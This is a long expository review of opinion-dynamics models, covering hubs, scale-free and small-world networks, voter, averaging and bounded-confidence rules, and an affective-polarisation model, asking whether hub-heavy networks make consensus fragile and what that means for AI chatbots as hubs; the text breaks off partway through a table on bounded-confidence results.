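# Do highly connected hubs make public consensus fragile, and what follows for AI chatbots

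## Networks, hubs and the rules by which opinions change

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions spread, converge or stay apart when people influence one another. Researchers usually study this with an opinion-dynamics model, a set of rules for how people change their opinions after encountering those of others. A modeller represents a population as a network, gives each member a starting opinion, applies the rules repeatedly, and looks at where the opinions settle. *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey of the field by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), notes that physicists, sociologists, economists and computer scientists have built such models, often in parallel and using their own terms.

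Published models disagree on whether hubs, the few members with vastly more connections than everyone else, make it easier or harder for a population to agree. In one model of affective polarisation (trust in one's own political side combined with dislike of the other side), hubs and short paths between members hinder agreement. In older and simpler models, hubs speed up agreement and may even determine what people agree on. Other work finds that hubs matter less than the ordinary members who listen to others. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use different networks, different rules for how people change their minds, and different definitions of a fragile consensus.

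The dispute has practical importance because of AI chatbots. A few companies run them and very many people consult them, so on a network diagram they look much like hubs with an enormous number of links. Whether they resemble hubs in other ways depends on the assumptions in the models of opinion change.

### Degree, hubs and short paths

A network consists of members and the links between them, and a member's degree is the number of links it has. If Ana knows Ben, Carl and Dina, who each know only Ana, then Ana has degree 3, the others have degree 1, and the average is 1.5. When links have a direction, as when one account follows another, each member has two degrees, the number of followers it has and the number of accounts it follows.

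A hub is a member whose degree is far above the average. There is no agreed threshold, but Ana, at twice the average, is a weak example, and the social media platform Bluesky has a better one. For *A Blue Start*, Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all the follows on the platform up to October 2025, about 2.4 billion among 36.4 million accounts. The average account had 66 followers, and 13.6 million accounts had none. The largest hub, Bluesky's official account, had 28 million followers, which is more than 400,000 times the average and about three quarters of all the accounts in the network.

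In a scale-free network, degrees follow a power law, meaning that the fraction of members with degree k is proportional to k^(−α) for some fixed exponent α. When α = 2, members with ten times the degree are one hundredth as common. If 10,000 members have exactly 10 links, about 100 have exactly 100, and one has 1,000. The same ratio holds from any starting degree, so no degree is typical, which is why these networks are called "scale-free". Human height, by contrast, does have a typical value, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. When α lies between 2 and 3, the average degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the variance increases without limit, and the biggest hubs come to dominate any calculation that involves squared degrees. Many theorems about scale-free networks rely on this fact. The best-known process that produces such networks is preferential attachment,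 in which newcomers link to existing members in proportion to the links those members already have.

Small-world networks combine tightly knit neighbourhoods with short paths between any two members. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows the five nearest people on either side. Two thirds of the pairs among a person's acquaintances know each other, but a message needs 100 steps to reach the far side of the circle, and the average distance between two people is about 50 steps. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 that replacing a small fraction of the links with links to people picked at random greatly shortens the average distance while leaving the neighbourhoods almost intact. If every link were random, the average distance would be about 3 steps, but only about 1% of the pairs among a person's acquaintances would know each other.

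Everyone in that rewired circle still has roughly ten links, so it is a small world without hubs. Hubs tend to shorten paths, but a network can have short paths without them. If a model changes both at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused the result.

There is solid evidence that paths in real social networks are short. Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026), in *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, fitted curves to 254 real networks, 88 of them social. In the social networks, the average distance is roughly 1.38 + 0.60 × log₁₀ n, where n is the number of members. This gives 3.2 steps for a thousand people and 5.0 for a million, though networks of the same size can differ by a factor of two. Two acquaintances of the same member are less likely to know each other in larger networks. In the fitted curves, the share of such pairs who do falls from about 13% at a thousand members to under 2%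 at a million, a much slower decline than in a purely random network, where it would fall in proportion to 1/n.

Facebook has shorter paths and more clustering than the networks on the curve. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) analysed all 721 million active users as of May 2011 and found an average distance of 4.7 links between them. For a user with 100 friends, 14% of the pairs among those friends were friends with each other. *Bluesky* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) found that in its first fifteen months that platform also had short paths and more clustering than random networks with the same degrees.

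### How far real social networks are scale-free

Very large hubs clearly exist, but network scientists have disagreed for two decades about the narrower question of whether degrees follow a power law.

The largest test is by Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*. For each of 928 network data sets, they found the range of high degrees that a power law fitted best, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other curves over the same range. This procedure favours the power law, because the range is chosen to suit it. Even so, only 4% of the data sets met the strictest standard, and 49% showed no evidence of scale-free structure, direct or indirect. Half of the social networks showed no evidence, and none met either of the two strictest standards. A log-normal curve, which also allows for a long tail of large degrees, fitted at least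 as well as the power law in 88% of the data sets.

The replies mostly dispute the definition of a scale-free network. In *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, responding to an earlier version, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody should expect a pure power law from noisy data, just as nobody expects Newton's laws to look perfect in the presence of friction. They accept any distribution whose tail tends towards a power law, whatever its shape at lower degrees. By that definition, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 real networks are scale-free. They acknowledge that no hypothesis test is possible for such a broad class of distributions, so they check whether several estimators agree, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a technique from the physics of phase transitions to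 examine how the degree distribution changes across smaller samples of the same network. It concludes that many real networks have an underlying scale-free structure that their limited size obscures.

Holme's *Rare and everywhere* (2019) traces the dispute over scale-free networks to two meanings of the term. Some researchers use it for the ideal network that would result if growth continued forever by the same process, while others use it for the finite data they have. Holme thinks knowing whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than knowing whether a power law fits it.

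That seems right in most cases for hubs and consensus, because the models mainly need some members to have far more links than others. It fails for results that depend on the variance in the number of links growing without limit. If most networks were scale-free with an exponent between 2 and 3, the ratio of the average squared degree to the square of the average degree should climb steeply as networks get larger. In a separate test, Broido and Clauset found no such general trend, and many networks with a few hundred members had higher ratios than networks thousands of times their size. A theorem about infinite scale-free networks can therefore indicate a tendency, but it doesn't give reliable numbers for any actual population.

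The distribution of connections differs a good deal between platforms. On Facebook in 2011 the average user had 190 friends and the median user 99. A power law appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the Facebook curve visibly bends, and Ugander and colleagues rejected the power law for it. *Revisiting Degree Distribution Models for Social Graph Analysis* (2011) also rejected the power law for a set of online social networks, where a mixed curve (part power law, part log-normal) generally gave errors at least a hundred times smaller. On Bluesky, Quelle and Bovet fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 to the follower counts, below the range that the classic theory assumes.

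Product design partly determines how large hubs can get. Facebook friendships were mutual and the company capped them at 5,000 per user, so no hub could have more than about 26 times the average number of friends. Following on Bluesky is one-way and requires nothing from the followed account, and the largest hub there reaches most of the network.

### Four rules for changing one's mind

The network determines who can influence whom. The update rule determines what that influence does, and here the models part ways.

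The simplest rule is the voter model. Each person holds one of two opinions. In the version that Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, reviews, one picks a person i at random, picks one of i's neighbours j at random, and lets i copy j:

sᵢ(t+1) = sⱼ(t)

where sᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i at time t. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all know each other, Ana says yes and the other two say no. If the draw picks Ana, she copies a no and the matter is closed. If it picks Ben or Carl, he has an even chance of copying Ana and an even chance of copying the other no. Following all the branches, yes wins with probability one third, exactly its starting share. Now delete the link between Ben and Carl, so that Ana is the only person either of them can copy. Her chance of winning rises to one half. Even with three people, position counts.

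In the voter model, a finite, connected population always reaches unanimity eventually. From any mixed state, some sequence of chance updates leads there, and given unlimited time such a sequence will occur. Unanimity is then permanent, because there is no other opinion left to copy. But the wait can be very long. For an evenly divided population in which everyone knows everyone, Redner's formula gives an average of about 0.69 × N rounds, where N is the number of people and each person updates about once per round. If a million people each reconsider once a day, the average wait is about 1,900 years.

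DeGroot averaging treats an opinion as a number, say from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for). In each round everyone moves to a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, usually including their own:

sᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

The weight pᵢⱼ is how much weight person i gives to person j's opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ana starts at 0 and Ben at 1. Ana gives three quarters of her weight to her own opinion and a quarter to Ben's, while Ben splits his evenly. After one round they are at 0.25 and 0.5, after two at about 0.31 and 0.38, and they approach 1/3. The result is nearer to Ana's starting point because she gives Ben's opinion less weight than he gives hers. DeGroot averaging produces consensus whenever everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and people keep some weight on their own opinion. Disagreement lasts if the population contains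 separate groups that ignore all outsiders. It also lasts in the unusual case where two people fully adopt each other's opinion every round, so that they swap 0 and 1 forever.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds attachment to one's first opinion. Each person i has a fixed initial opinion uᵢ and a susceptibility λᵢ between 0 and 1:

sᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) uᵢ

With λ = 1 for everybody, this is DeGroot averaging again. Modellers call a person with λ = 0, who never moves at all, a stubborn agent. If Ana again starts at 0 and Ben at 1, both have λ = 0.5, and each listens only to the other, Ana ends at 1/3 and Ben at 2/3. They move closer but never agree, however long they talk. Lasting disagreement is the normal outcome in this model. The main exceptions are a population whose first opinions already matched, and a connected population in which only one person has any attachment to a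 first opinion. In the second case, everyone ends up where that person began.

Bounded confidence works differently: people ignore opinions too far from their own. There are two common versions. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two linked people meet, and if their opinions differ by no more than a threshold r, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ(t) + μ (sⱼ(t) − sᵢ(t)), if |sᵢ(t) − sⱼ(t)| ≤ r

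Otherwise neither moves. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone updates at once, and each person takes the plain average of all the opinions within r of their own:

sᵢ(t+1) = average of sⱼ(t) over all neighbours j with |sⱼ(t) − sᵢ(t)| ≤ r

In a simple example, Ana, Ben and Carl all know one another and hold opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1. In each round, each person moves to the average of their own opinion and any others within a distance r of it. If r is 0.5, Ana and Ben both move to 0.2, while Carl, who is 0.6 away from Ben, is out of range of both and stays at 1 permanently. If r is 0.6, Ben and Carl also influence each other, and after one round the three hold opinions of 0.2, 0.47 and 0.7. They are then all within range of one another, and in the next round they agree on about 0.46. A small change in tolerance can therefore decide whether bounded confidence leads to consensus or lasting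 disagreement.

Shirzadi and colleagues call every final state short of consensus "polarisation". The word is more useful if it means only a lasting split into two opposed camps, such as Ana and Ben against Carl. A split into three or more clusters is called fragmentation.

### What "fragile" can mean

Writers who call a hub-dominated network fragile may mean that it falls apart when its hubs disappear, that its members struggle to reach agreement, or that their agreement, once reached, is easy to overturn. These are separate properties, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

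*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents are connected, but not how their opinions change. The agents run on large language models and are the members of Moltbook, a social platform launched in January 2026. The study gathered 1.5 million comments from a data set of 39,924 agents and drew a link from each commenter to the post's author. The median agent had received comments from 6 others, and the most popular from 1,031. The distribution has a heavy tail, though the study does not call it strictly scale-free. A dense core of 343 agents, 0.9% of the total, held a large share of the links.

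The researchers then deleted agents and measured the largest group that remained connected. Deleting a random 20% of agents left a group 78% of the original size, close to the maximum possible 80%. Deleting the 20% who had received comments from the most others left 49%. Deleting the 20% who had commented on the most others left only 15%, and the top 1% of those commenters alone accounted for a quarter of the network. Moltbook's connectivity depends more on its most active commenters than on its most popular authors.

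That result about connectivity is sound, but the study recorded no opinions, so it cannot show whether the agents agreed on anything, whether agreement came slowly, or whether it would have survived a challenge. A link in this network means that one agent commented on another's post. One agent wrote more than 120,000 comments, and an agent that active can connect the network even if it never changes what other agents write.

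A simple example shows how much the three properties can differ. In a network of 100 people who each know only one central person, opinions change by DeGroot averaging. Each of the hundred gives half their weight to themselves and half to the centre, while the centre gives half to itself and spreads the rest evenly over the hundred. Removing the centre would leave 100 isolated people, so the network is structurally as fragile as possible. Yet agreement comes fast. The differences among the hundred halve every round and after ten rounds are below a thousandth of what they were, and the same would hold for a million people. How secure that agreement is depends on who changes their mind. If everyone has settled on 0 and one person then switches to 1 before the averaging resumes, the group moves to 0.005 when that person is one of the hundred and to 0.5 when it is the centre.

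## The case that hubs and short paths make consensus harder

None of the four update rules makes people recoil from an opinion. But some people reject an idea because a group they dislike supports it, and once a model includes that reaction, extra ties can push a population's opinions apart. *Affective Polarization on Small-World and Scale-Free Networks* (Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. It concludes that consensus is fragile in networks with power-law degrees and that short paths make it even harder, which is roughly the reverse of the voter model's result. Because real social networks have short paths and very large hubs, the paper presents this as a reason why real societies don't reach perfect agreement.

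### Towards friends, away from opponents

In their model each person belongs permanently to one of two parties, red or blue, and holds one of two choices, such as wearing a mask or going without. A person's friends are their neighbours in the same party, and their opponents are their neighbours in the other one. At each step the model picks one person at random and computes

S = α × (friends for − friends against)/d − β × (opponents for − opponents against)/d

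where d is the person's total number of neighbours. The weight α stands for in-group love and β for out-group hate. The person adopts the choice if S is above a threshold δ, drops it if S is below −δ, and otherwise changes nothing. The results below all set δ to zero, so the slightest imbalance decides.

Suppose Ana has ten neighbours. Six are friends, five of whom wear masks, and four are opponents, all of whom wear masks. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, her friends contribute 0.4 × (5 − 1)/10 = 0.16 and her opponents subtract 0.2 × 4/10 = 0.08, so she wears a mask. If β rises to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.04 and she goes without a mask, although nine of her ten neighbours wear one.

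Most of the results assume that the choice starts out equally popular in both parties, say at 60%. The level of support then cancels out, and only a person's mix of friends and opponents matters. A person goes along with the popular choice if α times their share of friends exceeds β times their share of opponents, which means that opponents must make up less than α/(α + β) of their neighbours. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, this tipping share is two thirds, and nearly all the later results depend on who exceeds it.

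Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman introduced the rule in *Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (2024), followed by a journal version, *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025). They began with a population in which everyone sees everyone. If the parties are equally large, each person faces 50% opponents, and consensus forms whenever love is stronger than hate. If reds make up 80%, a blue person faces 80% opponents. When love is twice as strong as hate, the tipping share is two thirds, so the blues reject the popular choice and the reds adopt it. The population then splits along party lines even though both parties started with the same opinions. When hate is much stronger than love, each party splits evenly, but that balance is unstable, and a few people changing their minds turn it into a party-line split.

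In one of their runs with unequal starting opinions, both parties move towards the same choice and nearly reach full agreement, but the choice's popularity in the majority then sets off a reversal in the minority. They compare this to political negotiations that collapse on the verge of a deal.

### A ring of two parties

To study short paths, Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe use the rewired circle of Watts and Strogatz, with p as the probability that the modeller redirects any given link to a random person. They colour one continuous arc of the circle red and the rest blue. Before any rewiring, almost everybody has only friends for neighbours, and the few exceptions live where the arcs meet. (This requires that people have few links relative to the population, at most √N × ln N for N people, or about 13,800 links in a population of a million.)

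After rewiring, a fraction p of a person's links lead to random members of the population. If reds make up a share r, then on average a blue person's neighbours include a share p × r of opponents, and a red person's include p × (1 − r). The minority meets more opponents, so it tips first. Consensus therefore follows as long as

p < α / ((α + β) × max(r, 1 − r))

Above that value, the population divides along party lines, and the minority takes the unpopular choice. If p also exceeds α/((α + β) × min(r, 1 − r)), each party splits evenly. This even split can happen only when hate outweighs love.

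In their illustration, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and 80% of the population is red, so the threshold is 0.4/(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.83. A society agrees below that threshold and divides above it. Rewiring shortens paths, so they conclude that a smaller world makes consensus harder.

### Shorter paths or more opponents

The threshold is correct for the equations, but rewiring this ring both shortens paths and puts people in touch with the other party.

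Path lengths fall sharply long before the threshold. Without rewiring, a million people in a ring with ten links each are 50,000 steps apart on average. In *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model*, adding about 3.5 shortcuts to such a ring halves the average distance, and adding 44 reduces it to a tenth. According to the review *The structure and function of complex networks*, the proportional reduction for a given number of links per person depends only on the number of shortcuts, so the same 44 are enough for a million people. That is 44 links out of five million, or a p of about 0.00001.

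At p = 0.1, half a million links have moved, and the typical distance is only a few steps longer than in a fully random network. But only 8% of the neighbours of someone in the 20% minority are opponents, far below the two thirds needed to make them switch sides. A little rewiring leaves most neighbourhoods intact, and on this ring those neighbourhoods consist of people from the same party. Consensus lasts until p reaches 0.83, and distances barely change between 0.1 and 0.83.

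Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe remark in a footnote that scattering the colours at random around the circle gives the same result as setting p = 1. So a ring with no shortcuts, whose members are 50,000 steps apart, ends in the same party-line split as a fully random network. Scattering the colours is therefore enough to destroy the consensus, even when the paths are as long as they can be.

Populations with almost the same path lengths can also reach different outcomes. In the 2024 work, Nettasinghe and colleagues also studied networks in which two people of the same party have a link with probability ρ and two people of different parties with probability 1 − ρ. With α = 0.8, β = 0.7 and 65% reds, the population agrees at ρ = 0.7 and splits along party lines at ρ = 0.5. In both cases, about half of all pairs have a direct link and the others are two steps apart, so the average distance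 is 1.48 steps in the population that agrees and 1.50 in the one that splits. The minority's exposure to opponents differs much more. Opponents make up 44% of a minority member's neighbours at ρ = 0.7, which is below the tipping share of 53%, and 65% at ρ = 0.5, which is above it.

In this model, cross-party contact undermines agreement, while homophily, the tendency of people to have links to others like themselves, protects it. This goes against the common advice to bring divided groups together. Nettasinghe and colleagues also show that extra contact can break up an existing consensus. They suggest that ρ can be read as the balance of news coverage, in which case a news outlet that dwells on what the other side is doing could have the same effect without anyone gaining a new acquaintance. Within a fixed network, however, consensus is hard to reach under some conditions but stable wherever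 the theorem predicts it, so small disturbances die out.

Another problem with the ring results is that the theorem relies on a mean-field approximation, which replaces each person's actual neighbours with the average neighbour. At p = 0.5, 40% of the average minority member's neighbours are opponents, so that member conforms. But people with ten links do not all have exactly four opponents. If each link has an independent 40% chance of leading to an opponent, about 5% of the minority have seven or more, which puts them over the tipping share. So about 1% of the whole population would hold out in a network without hubs, where the theorem gives perfect consensus.

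### Hubs with many opponents and few friends

For scale-free networks, Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe drop the assumption that all members of a party have the same mix of neighbours. They group people by how many friends (f) and opponents (e) they have, and follow each group separately. They draw f and e independently, each from a power law.

Their main result is a condition that guarantees consensus from an equal start:

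α/β > (largest number of opponents anyone has) / (smallest number of friends anyone has)

The worst-placed person possible would have the most opponents and the fewest friends. If even this person's friends outweigh their opponents, the same holds for everyone, and everyone adopts the popular choice. If opponents would outweigh friends even for a person with the most friends and the fewest opponents, each party splits evenly.

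A heavy tail makes the guarantee hard to satisfy, because the largest number of opponents grows with the biggest hub while the smallest number of friends stays at one. In one demonstration, α was 0.15 and β was 0.001, so love was 150 times as strong as hate, and both parties started at 60% support. When nobody could have more than about 100 friends or opponents, the worst-placed person had one friend, with a weight of 0.15, and 99 opponents, with a combined weight of 0.099. The population reached perfect consensus. With the maximum raised to 1,000, the worst-placed person faced 999 opponents with a combined weight of 0.999, and some people rejected the popular choice.

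This is the best evidence for the fragility claim. Even when an opponent counts for only 1/150 of a friend, a long enough tail produces somebody who has too many opponents. The condition guarantees consensus, but consensus is possible without it. In a real network, the person with the most opponents may also have plenty of friends, and the person with one friend may have few opponents. Consensus depends on the highest ratio of opponents to friends that any single person has.

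The number of people who hold out also matters, and it can be calculated from the exponents in the paper. A person rejects the popular choice if they have more than 150 opponents per friend. The probability of having e opponents is proportional to e^(−2.4) in both parties, and the probability of having f friends is proportional to f^(−2.1) among blues and f^(−2.3) among reds.

1. Adding up e^(−2.4) over all values from 1 to 999 gives about 1.383. The values above 150 contribute about 0.00059 of this, so 4.3 people in 10,000 have more than 150 opponents. In the same way, 1.4 in 10,000 have more than 300.
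2. About 64% of blues have exactly one friend and 15% have exactly two.
3. Blues with one friend and more than 150 opponents make up 0.64 × 4.3, or about 2.75 in 10,000. Blues with two friends and more than 300 opponents add 0.15 × 1.4, or about 0.2. Those with three to six friends add less than 0.1 between them.
4. The total is about 3.0 in 10,000 blues. The same steps give 3.2 in 10,000 reds.

So the difference between "perfect consensus" and its failure is about three people in 10,000 changing sides, or 44 people in a population of 140,000. A society in which 99.97% agree has reached consensus in any ordinary sense of the word.

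These holdouts are hubs, each with more than 150 opponents, while the average person in this network has about two. Together they have 4 or 5% of all cross-party links. Their dissent slightly reduces the number of other people who dissent, because nearly all their links lead to the other party and people in this model move away from what their opponents do. A red hub who rejects masks therefore pushes its many blue neighbours towards wearing them.

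### How much the example depends on its assumptions

A ratio of 150 between love and hate strongly favors consensus, and a fair test should use a more realistic one. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (Nettasinghe, Rao and colleagues, 2024) estimated both weights from American Twitter posts about masks and lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. For masks, love was 15 times as strong as hate among all users and 8 times as strong among committed partisans. For lockdowns, the ratio was about 5 in both groups.

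These ratios produce more dissent in the same scale-free network. At a ratio of 15, at most 0.8% of people have enough opponents per friend to reject the popular choice, and at a ratio of 5, at most about 3.5% do. That is no longer negligible, but most of these people are hardly hubs. At a ratio of 5, two thirds of them have one friend and between six and fifteen opponents. Heavy tails raise the number of holdouts in this model, but chance would produce some even in a network without hubs. If everyone had exactly five links, with the same overall mix of friends and opponents, about 1.2% of people would have five opponents and no friends.

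The case for fragility is strongest when hate is as strong as love, and it depends as much on the hate as on the network. In another of their runs, Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe set both weights to 0.6 and again started both parties at 60% support. People with many more opponents than friends rejected the popular choice, and everyone else adopted it. Under the exponents of that run, about 22% of people have more opponents than friends, so dissent cannot exceed that share.

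Most of the hubs' effect also comes from drawing the numbers of friends and opponents independently. Under that assumption, someone with 500 opponents is as likely as anyone else to have just one friend, a chance of 64% or more. This seems implausible, because a popular person usually has many contacts on their own side as well. The rule divides by the total number of neighbours, so a hub with 500 friends and 500 opponents behaves exactly like a person with one of each. A hub therefore has a distinct effect only if its mix of friends and opponents is lopsided, and independent draws from heavy-tailed distributions produce very lopsided mixes.

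### The simulations, and where theory and simulation part

The scale-free results come from mean-field equations, so Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe checked them against step-by-step simulations on artificial networks of 140,000 people. The equations and simulations agreed closely when the parties started with opposite opinions. They agreed slightly less well in the run with equal weights and equal starts, where the simulated groups near the border between the two choices had not fully settled.

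They then used the real friendship network of Gowalla, a location-sharing social network with 196,591 members and 950,327 links. They invented the parties and opinions and assigned both at random, with half the members in each party. The three runs went as follows.

| Love α | Hate β | Initial support | Mean-field equations | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | blue 20%, red 80% | party-line split | party-line split, close match |
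| 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% in both | popular choice leads, more among reds | popular choice leads, more among blues |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 60% in both | full party-line split | slow drift towards the same split |

They attribute the mismatches to limited computing power, as a single simulation took about four days. That may explain the slow drift, but the disagreement over which party conforms more may have a simpler cause. They assigned members to parties at random, so the two parties should have the same degree distributions. The small differences between the fitted exponents (2.76 against 2.65 for opponents, for instance) are therefore probably noise, yet the equations use them to predict which party leads.

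Assigning parties at random also rules out the mechanism behind the scale-free argument. If every link is equally likely to lead to a friend or an opponent, someone with 100 links will have roughly 50 of each. In the run with love at 0.9 and hate at 0.1, the tipping share is 90%, and the chance that a person with 100 links exceeds it is far below one in a trillion. A person with one link has an even chance of being linked only to an opponent, and then always does the opposite of that opponent. On Gowalla, therefore, the likely holdouts are the least connected members, and the hubs conform. The simulations show that the equations roughly track the model on a real network, but not that real hubs make consensus harder.

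### Whether people really move away from their opponents

The results in this section all depend on repulsion, the tendency to move away from the opinions of people one dislikes or disagrees with. Repulsion has a strong effect in models. In *Why more contact may increase cultural polarization*, Flache and Macy placed 100 simulated people on a circle, with opinions between −1 and 1 and no fixed parties. When people's opinions could only move closer together, everyone eventually agreed. Flache and Macy then let people who disagreed strongly push each other's opinions apart, and measured polarisation from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (two equal camps at opposite extremes). Polarisation reached about 0.6 when each person had one neighbour on each side, and was close to 1 when each person was in contact with at least 10% of the population.

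In *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, Flache and Macy (2011) later found the same reversal for long-range ties between tightly knit communities. These ties help opinions converge under attraction alone, but with repulsion, even a very small amount of contact between communities sharply increases polarisation.

Turner and Smaldino (2018), in *Paths to Polarization*, repeated the experiment with 20 groups of five people each. They let each group settle on its own views and then added 20 ties between random people, and average polarisation rose. As a control, they added ties only between adjacent groups, to separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more ties. They again explain the long-range result by exposure. Distant groups have drifted further apart, so a long-range tie is more likely to connect people who repel each other. They also found that identical settings could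 end in high or low polarisation by chance, and that populations which began without extreme opinions polarised less. The average effect of long-range ties therefore does not reliably predict what one population will do.

The evidence that real people behave this way is mixed. Turner and Smaldino cite some studies that found people moving away from those they disagree with, and others that found no such effect where models predicted it. The Twitter estimates point towards repulsion. Liberals and conservatives supported masks at similar rates until American health authorities recommended them in April 2020, after which conservative support fell sharply. The model of Nettasinghe and colleagues reproduces this gap with the estimated weights, but the parties stay close together when β is set to zero.

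That is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about individuals. The estimates assume that every user sees every other user, so in each 15-day period all liberals receive the same figures for what their own side and the other side think, and so do all conservatives. There are only 24 periods, so the estimates are less precise than the millions of users make them look. Anything else that drove the parties apart in those weeks, such as statements by party leaders, would also appear in the estimates as out-group hate. The Twitter model also uses a smoother version of the rule, in which neighbours change the probability of switching, so its weights only roughly fit the scale-free example.

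The same uncertainty limits what the model can show about chatbots, since a chatbot could repel people in this way only if they saw it as belonging to the other side.

### When the hub is a persuader

In Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe's work, each of a hub's contacts treats it like any other neighbour, with no extra authority and no better chance of being heard. Many worries about influential accounts are instead about their power to get a message through.

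Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno (2024), in *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users*, modelled that power directly. They were inspired by X, formerly Twitter, which began selling subscriptions that rank a user's posts higher. They simulated 10,000 users with an average of eight links each and opinions from −1 to 1. At each step a random user may post a message, usually one close to their own opinion, and an algorithm decides which followers receive it. Each recipient's opinion then moves 0.1 towards the message or away from it, and is more likely to move away the further it is from the message. Followers whose opinions move away may also unfollow the user and follow a random person instead. Priority users bypass the algorithm, so all their followers receive everything they post.

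Greater reach on its own reduced polarisation. In settings that normally produce two opposed camps, each mostly following its own side, echo chambers weakened as the number of priority users increased. The effect was stronger when priority users posted only messages on their own side of the issue than when they also passed on ones they disagreed with. But even in the best case, almost 20% of all users needed priority for the echo chambers to disappear, which is unrealistic.

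Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues took settings that normally lead to consensus and added stubborn users, who held extreme opinions and never changed their minds. When these made up 2.4% of users, the population was about as likely to split into echo chambers as to agree. When the stubborn users also had priority, which extended their reach, 1.9% was enough. Priority lowered the critical number by about a fifth, so most of the effect came from stubbornness.

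Stubborn users in the centre had a different effect. Without priority they left the rest of the population polarised, while with it they drew people towards the middle, though opinions remained widely spread. These centrists also became hubs, which nobody had planned. People in this model drop only those whose opinion is more than 1 away from their own, and nobody is ever that far from the centre at 0, so the centrists never lost a follower. When they made up 20% of users, almost every link had a stubborn centrist at one or both ends, compared with 36% if links were random.

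The effect of a prominent user in this model therefore depends on what the user posts and whether the user can change their mind. The model provides less evidence about hubs in the sense of users with many connections. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran it on networks that started out scale-free, and a few promoted extremists could again divide the population, but constant unfollowing gradually wore away the original hubs. X had also restricted researchers' access, so they had no data on priority accounts and could not check whether promotion has these effects on the real platform.

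## The case that hubs bring agreement, and can dictate it

In the affective-polarisation model, hubs cause trouble because people recoil from their opponents. When influence only draws people together, hubs usually bring agreement sooner. They can also determine what everyone agrees on, even when the hubs are wrong.

### How hubs shorten the wait

In the voter model, where people copy random neighbours, N people who all know each other need about 0.69 × N rounds to agree from an even split. Sood and Redner (2005), in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, extended this result to networks in which some people have many more links than others:

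average rounds to consensus ≈ 0.69 × N × (average degree)² / (average squared degree)

When everyone has the same degree, the fraction equals 1 and the old result holds. Hubs account for most of the average squared degree, so they shrink the fraction, and the population agrees as quickly as a smaller one would. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, call N times the fraction the effective population size.

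The formula comes from counting links instead of people. Someone who copies a random neighbour is ten times as likely to copy a person with 100 links as a person with 10. The chance of copying a yes is therefore the share of link ends that belong to people who say yes. This chance is the same for everyone, however many links they have, so hubs and ordinary members soon hold each opinion in the same proportions. In one simulated population of 200,000, Sood and colleagues gave everyone with more links than average one opinion and everyone else the other. The difference between the groups vanished in under two rounds, and everyone agreed after 1,742.

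During that long second stage, the weighted share of yes moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall, until it reaches 0 or 1. When a person with k links changes their mind, the share moves by an amount proportional to k, which adds to the variance in proportion to k². Hubs therefore move the share in larger steps, so it reaches 0 or 1 sooner.

A million people with ten links each need about 1,900 years to agree if everyone reconsiders once a day. Suppose instead that their degrees, or numbers of links, follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5. By Sood and Redner's estimate, the largest hub then has about 10,000 times as many links as the least connected person. The average degree is about 3 times the smallest degree, and the average squared degree is about 300 times the square of the smallest. Dividing the square of the average degree by the average squared degree gives 9/300, or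 0.03, so the million people behave like 30,000 and agree after about 21,000 rounds, or 57 years. Hubs make consensus more than thirty times as fast here, but it is still slow.

Hubs speed up consensus more in larger populations. At an exponent of 2.5, the time to consensus is proportional to N^(2/3), so a population 100 times as large takes only about 22 times as long. Above an exponent of 3, hubs shorten the time by a fixed factor, and it again grows in proportion to N. Below an exponent of 2, the time hardly grows with N.

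The formula relies on a mean-field approximation, which ignores any tendency of hubs to link to other hubs, but simulations support it. Sood and Redner measured a growth exponent of 0.67 to 0.68, where the theory gives 0.667. Sood and colleagues found that correlations between neighbours' degrees changed the time to agreement by no more than 15%. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025), in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*, confirmed the pattern in networks of up to 5,000 members and found that populations agreed sooner when their largest hub was bigger. Mathematicians have only begun to prove such results for heavy-tailed networks.

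### Narrow-minded people on sparse networks

The voter model always ends in consensus, so hubs can change only how long that takes and which opinion wins. Bounded confidence models are a harder test of whether hubs bring agreement, because people who ignore opinions far from their own may never agree.

In *The bridges to consensus*, Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021) simulated the Hegselmann–Krause version with opinions from 0 to 1. They counted a population as in consensus when nearly everyone was in one opinion cluster, and estimated how much tolerance for differing opinions consensus requires in very large populations.

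| Network | Average degree | Hubs | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | N − 1 | no | 0.193 |
| Square grid | 12 | no | 0.080 |
| Square grid, 1% of links rewired | 12 | no | 0.065 |
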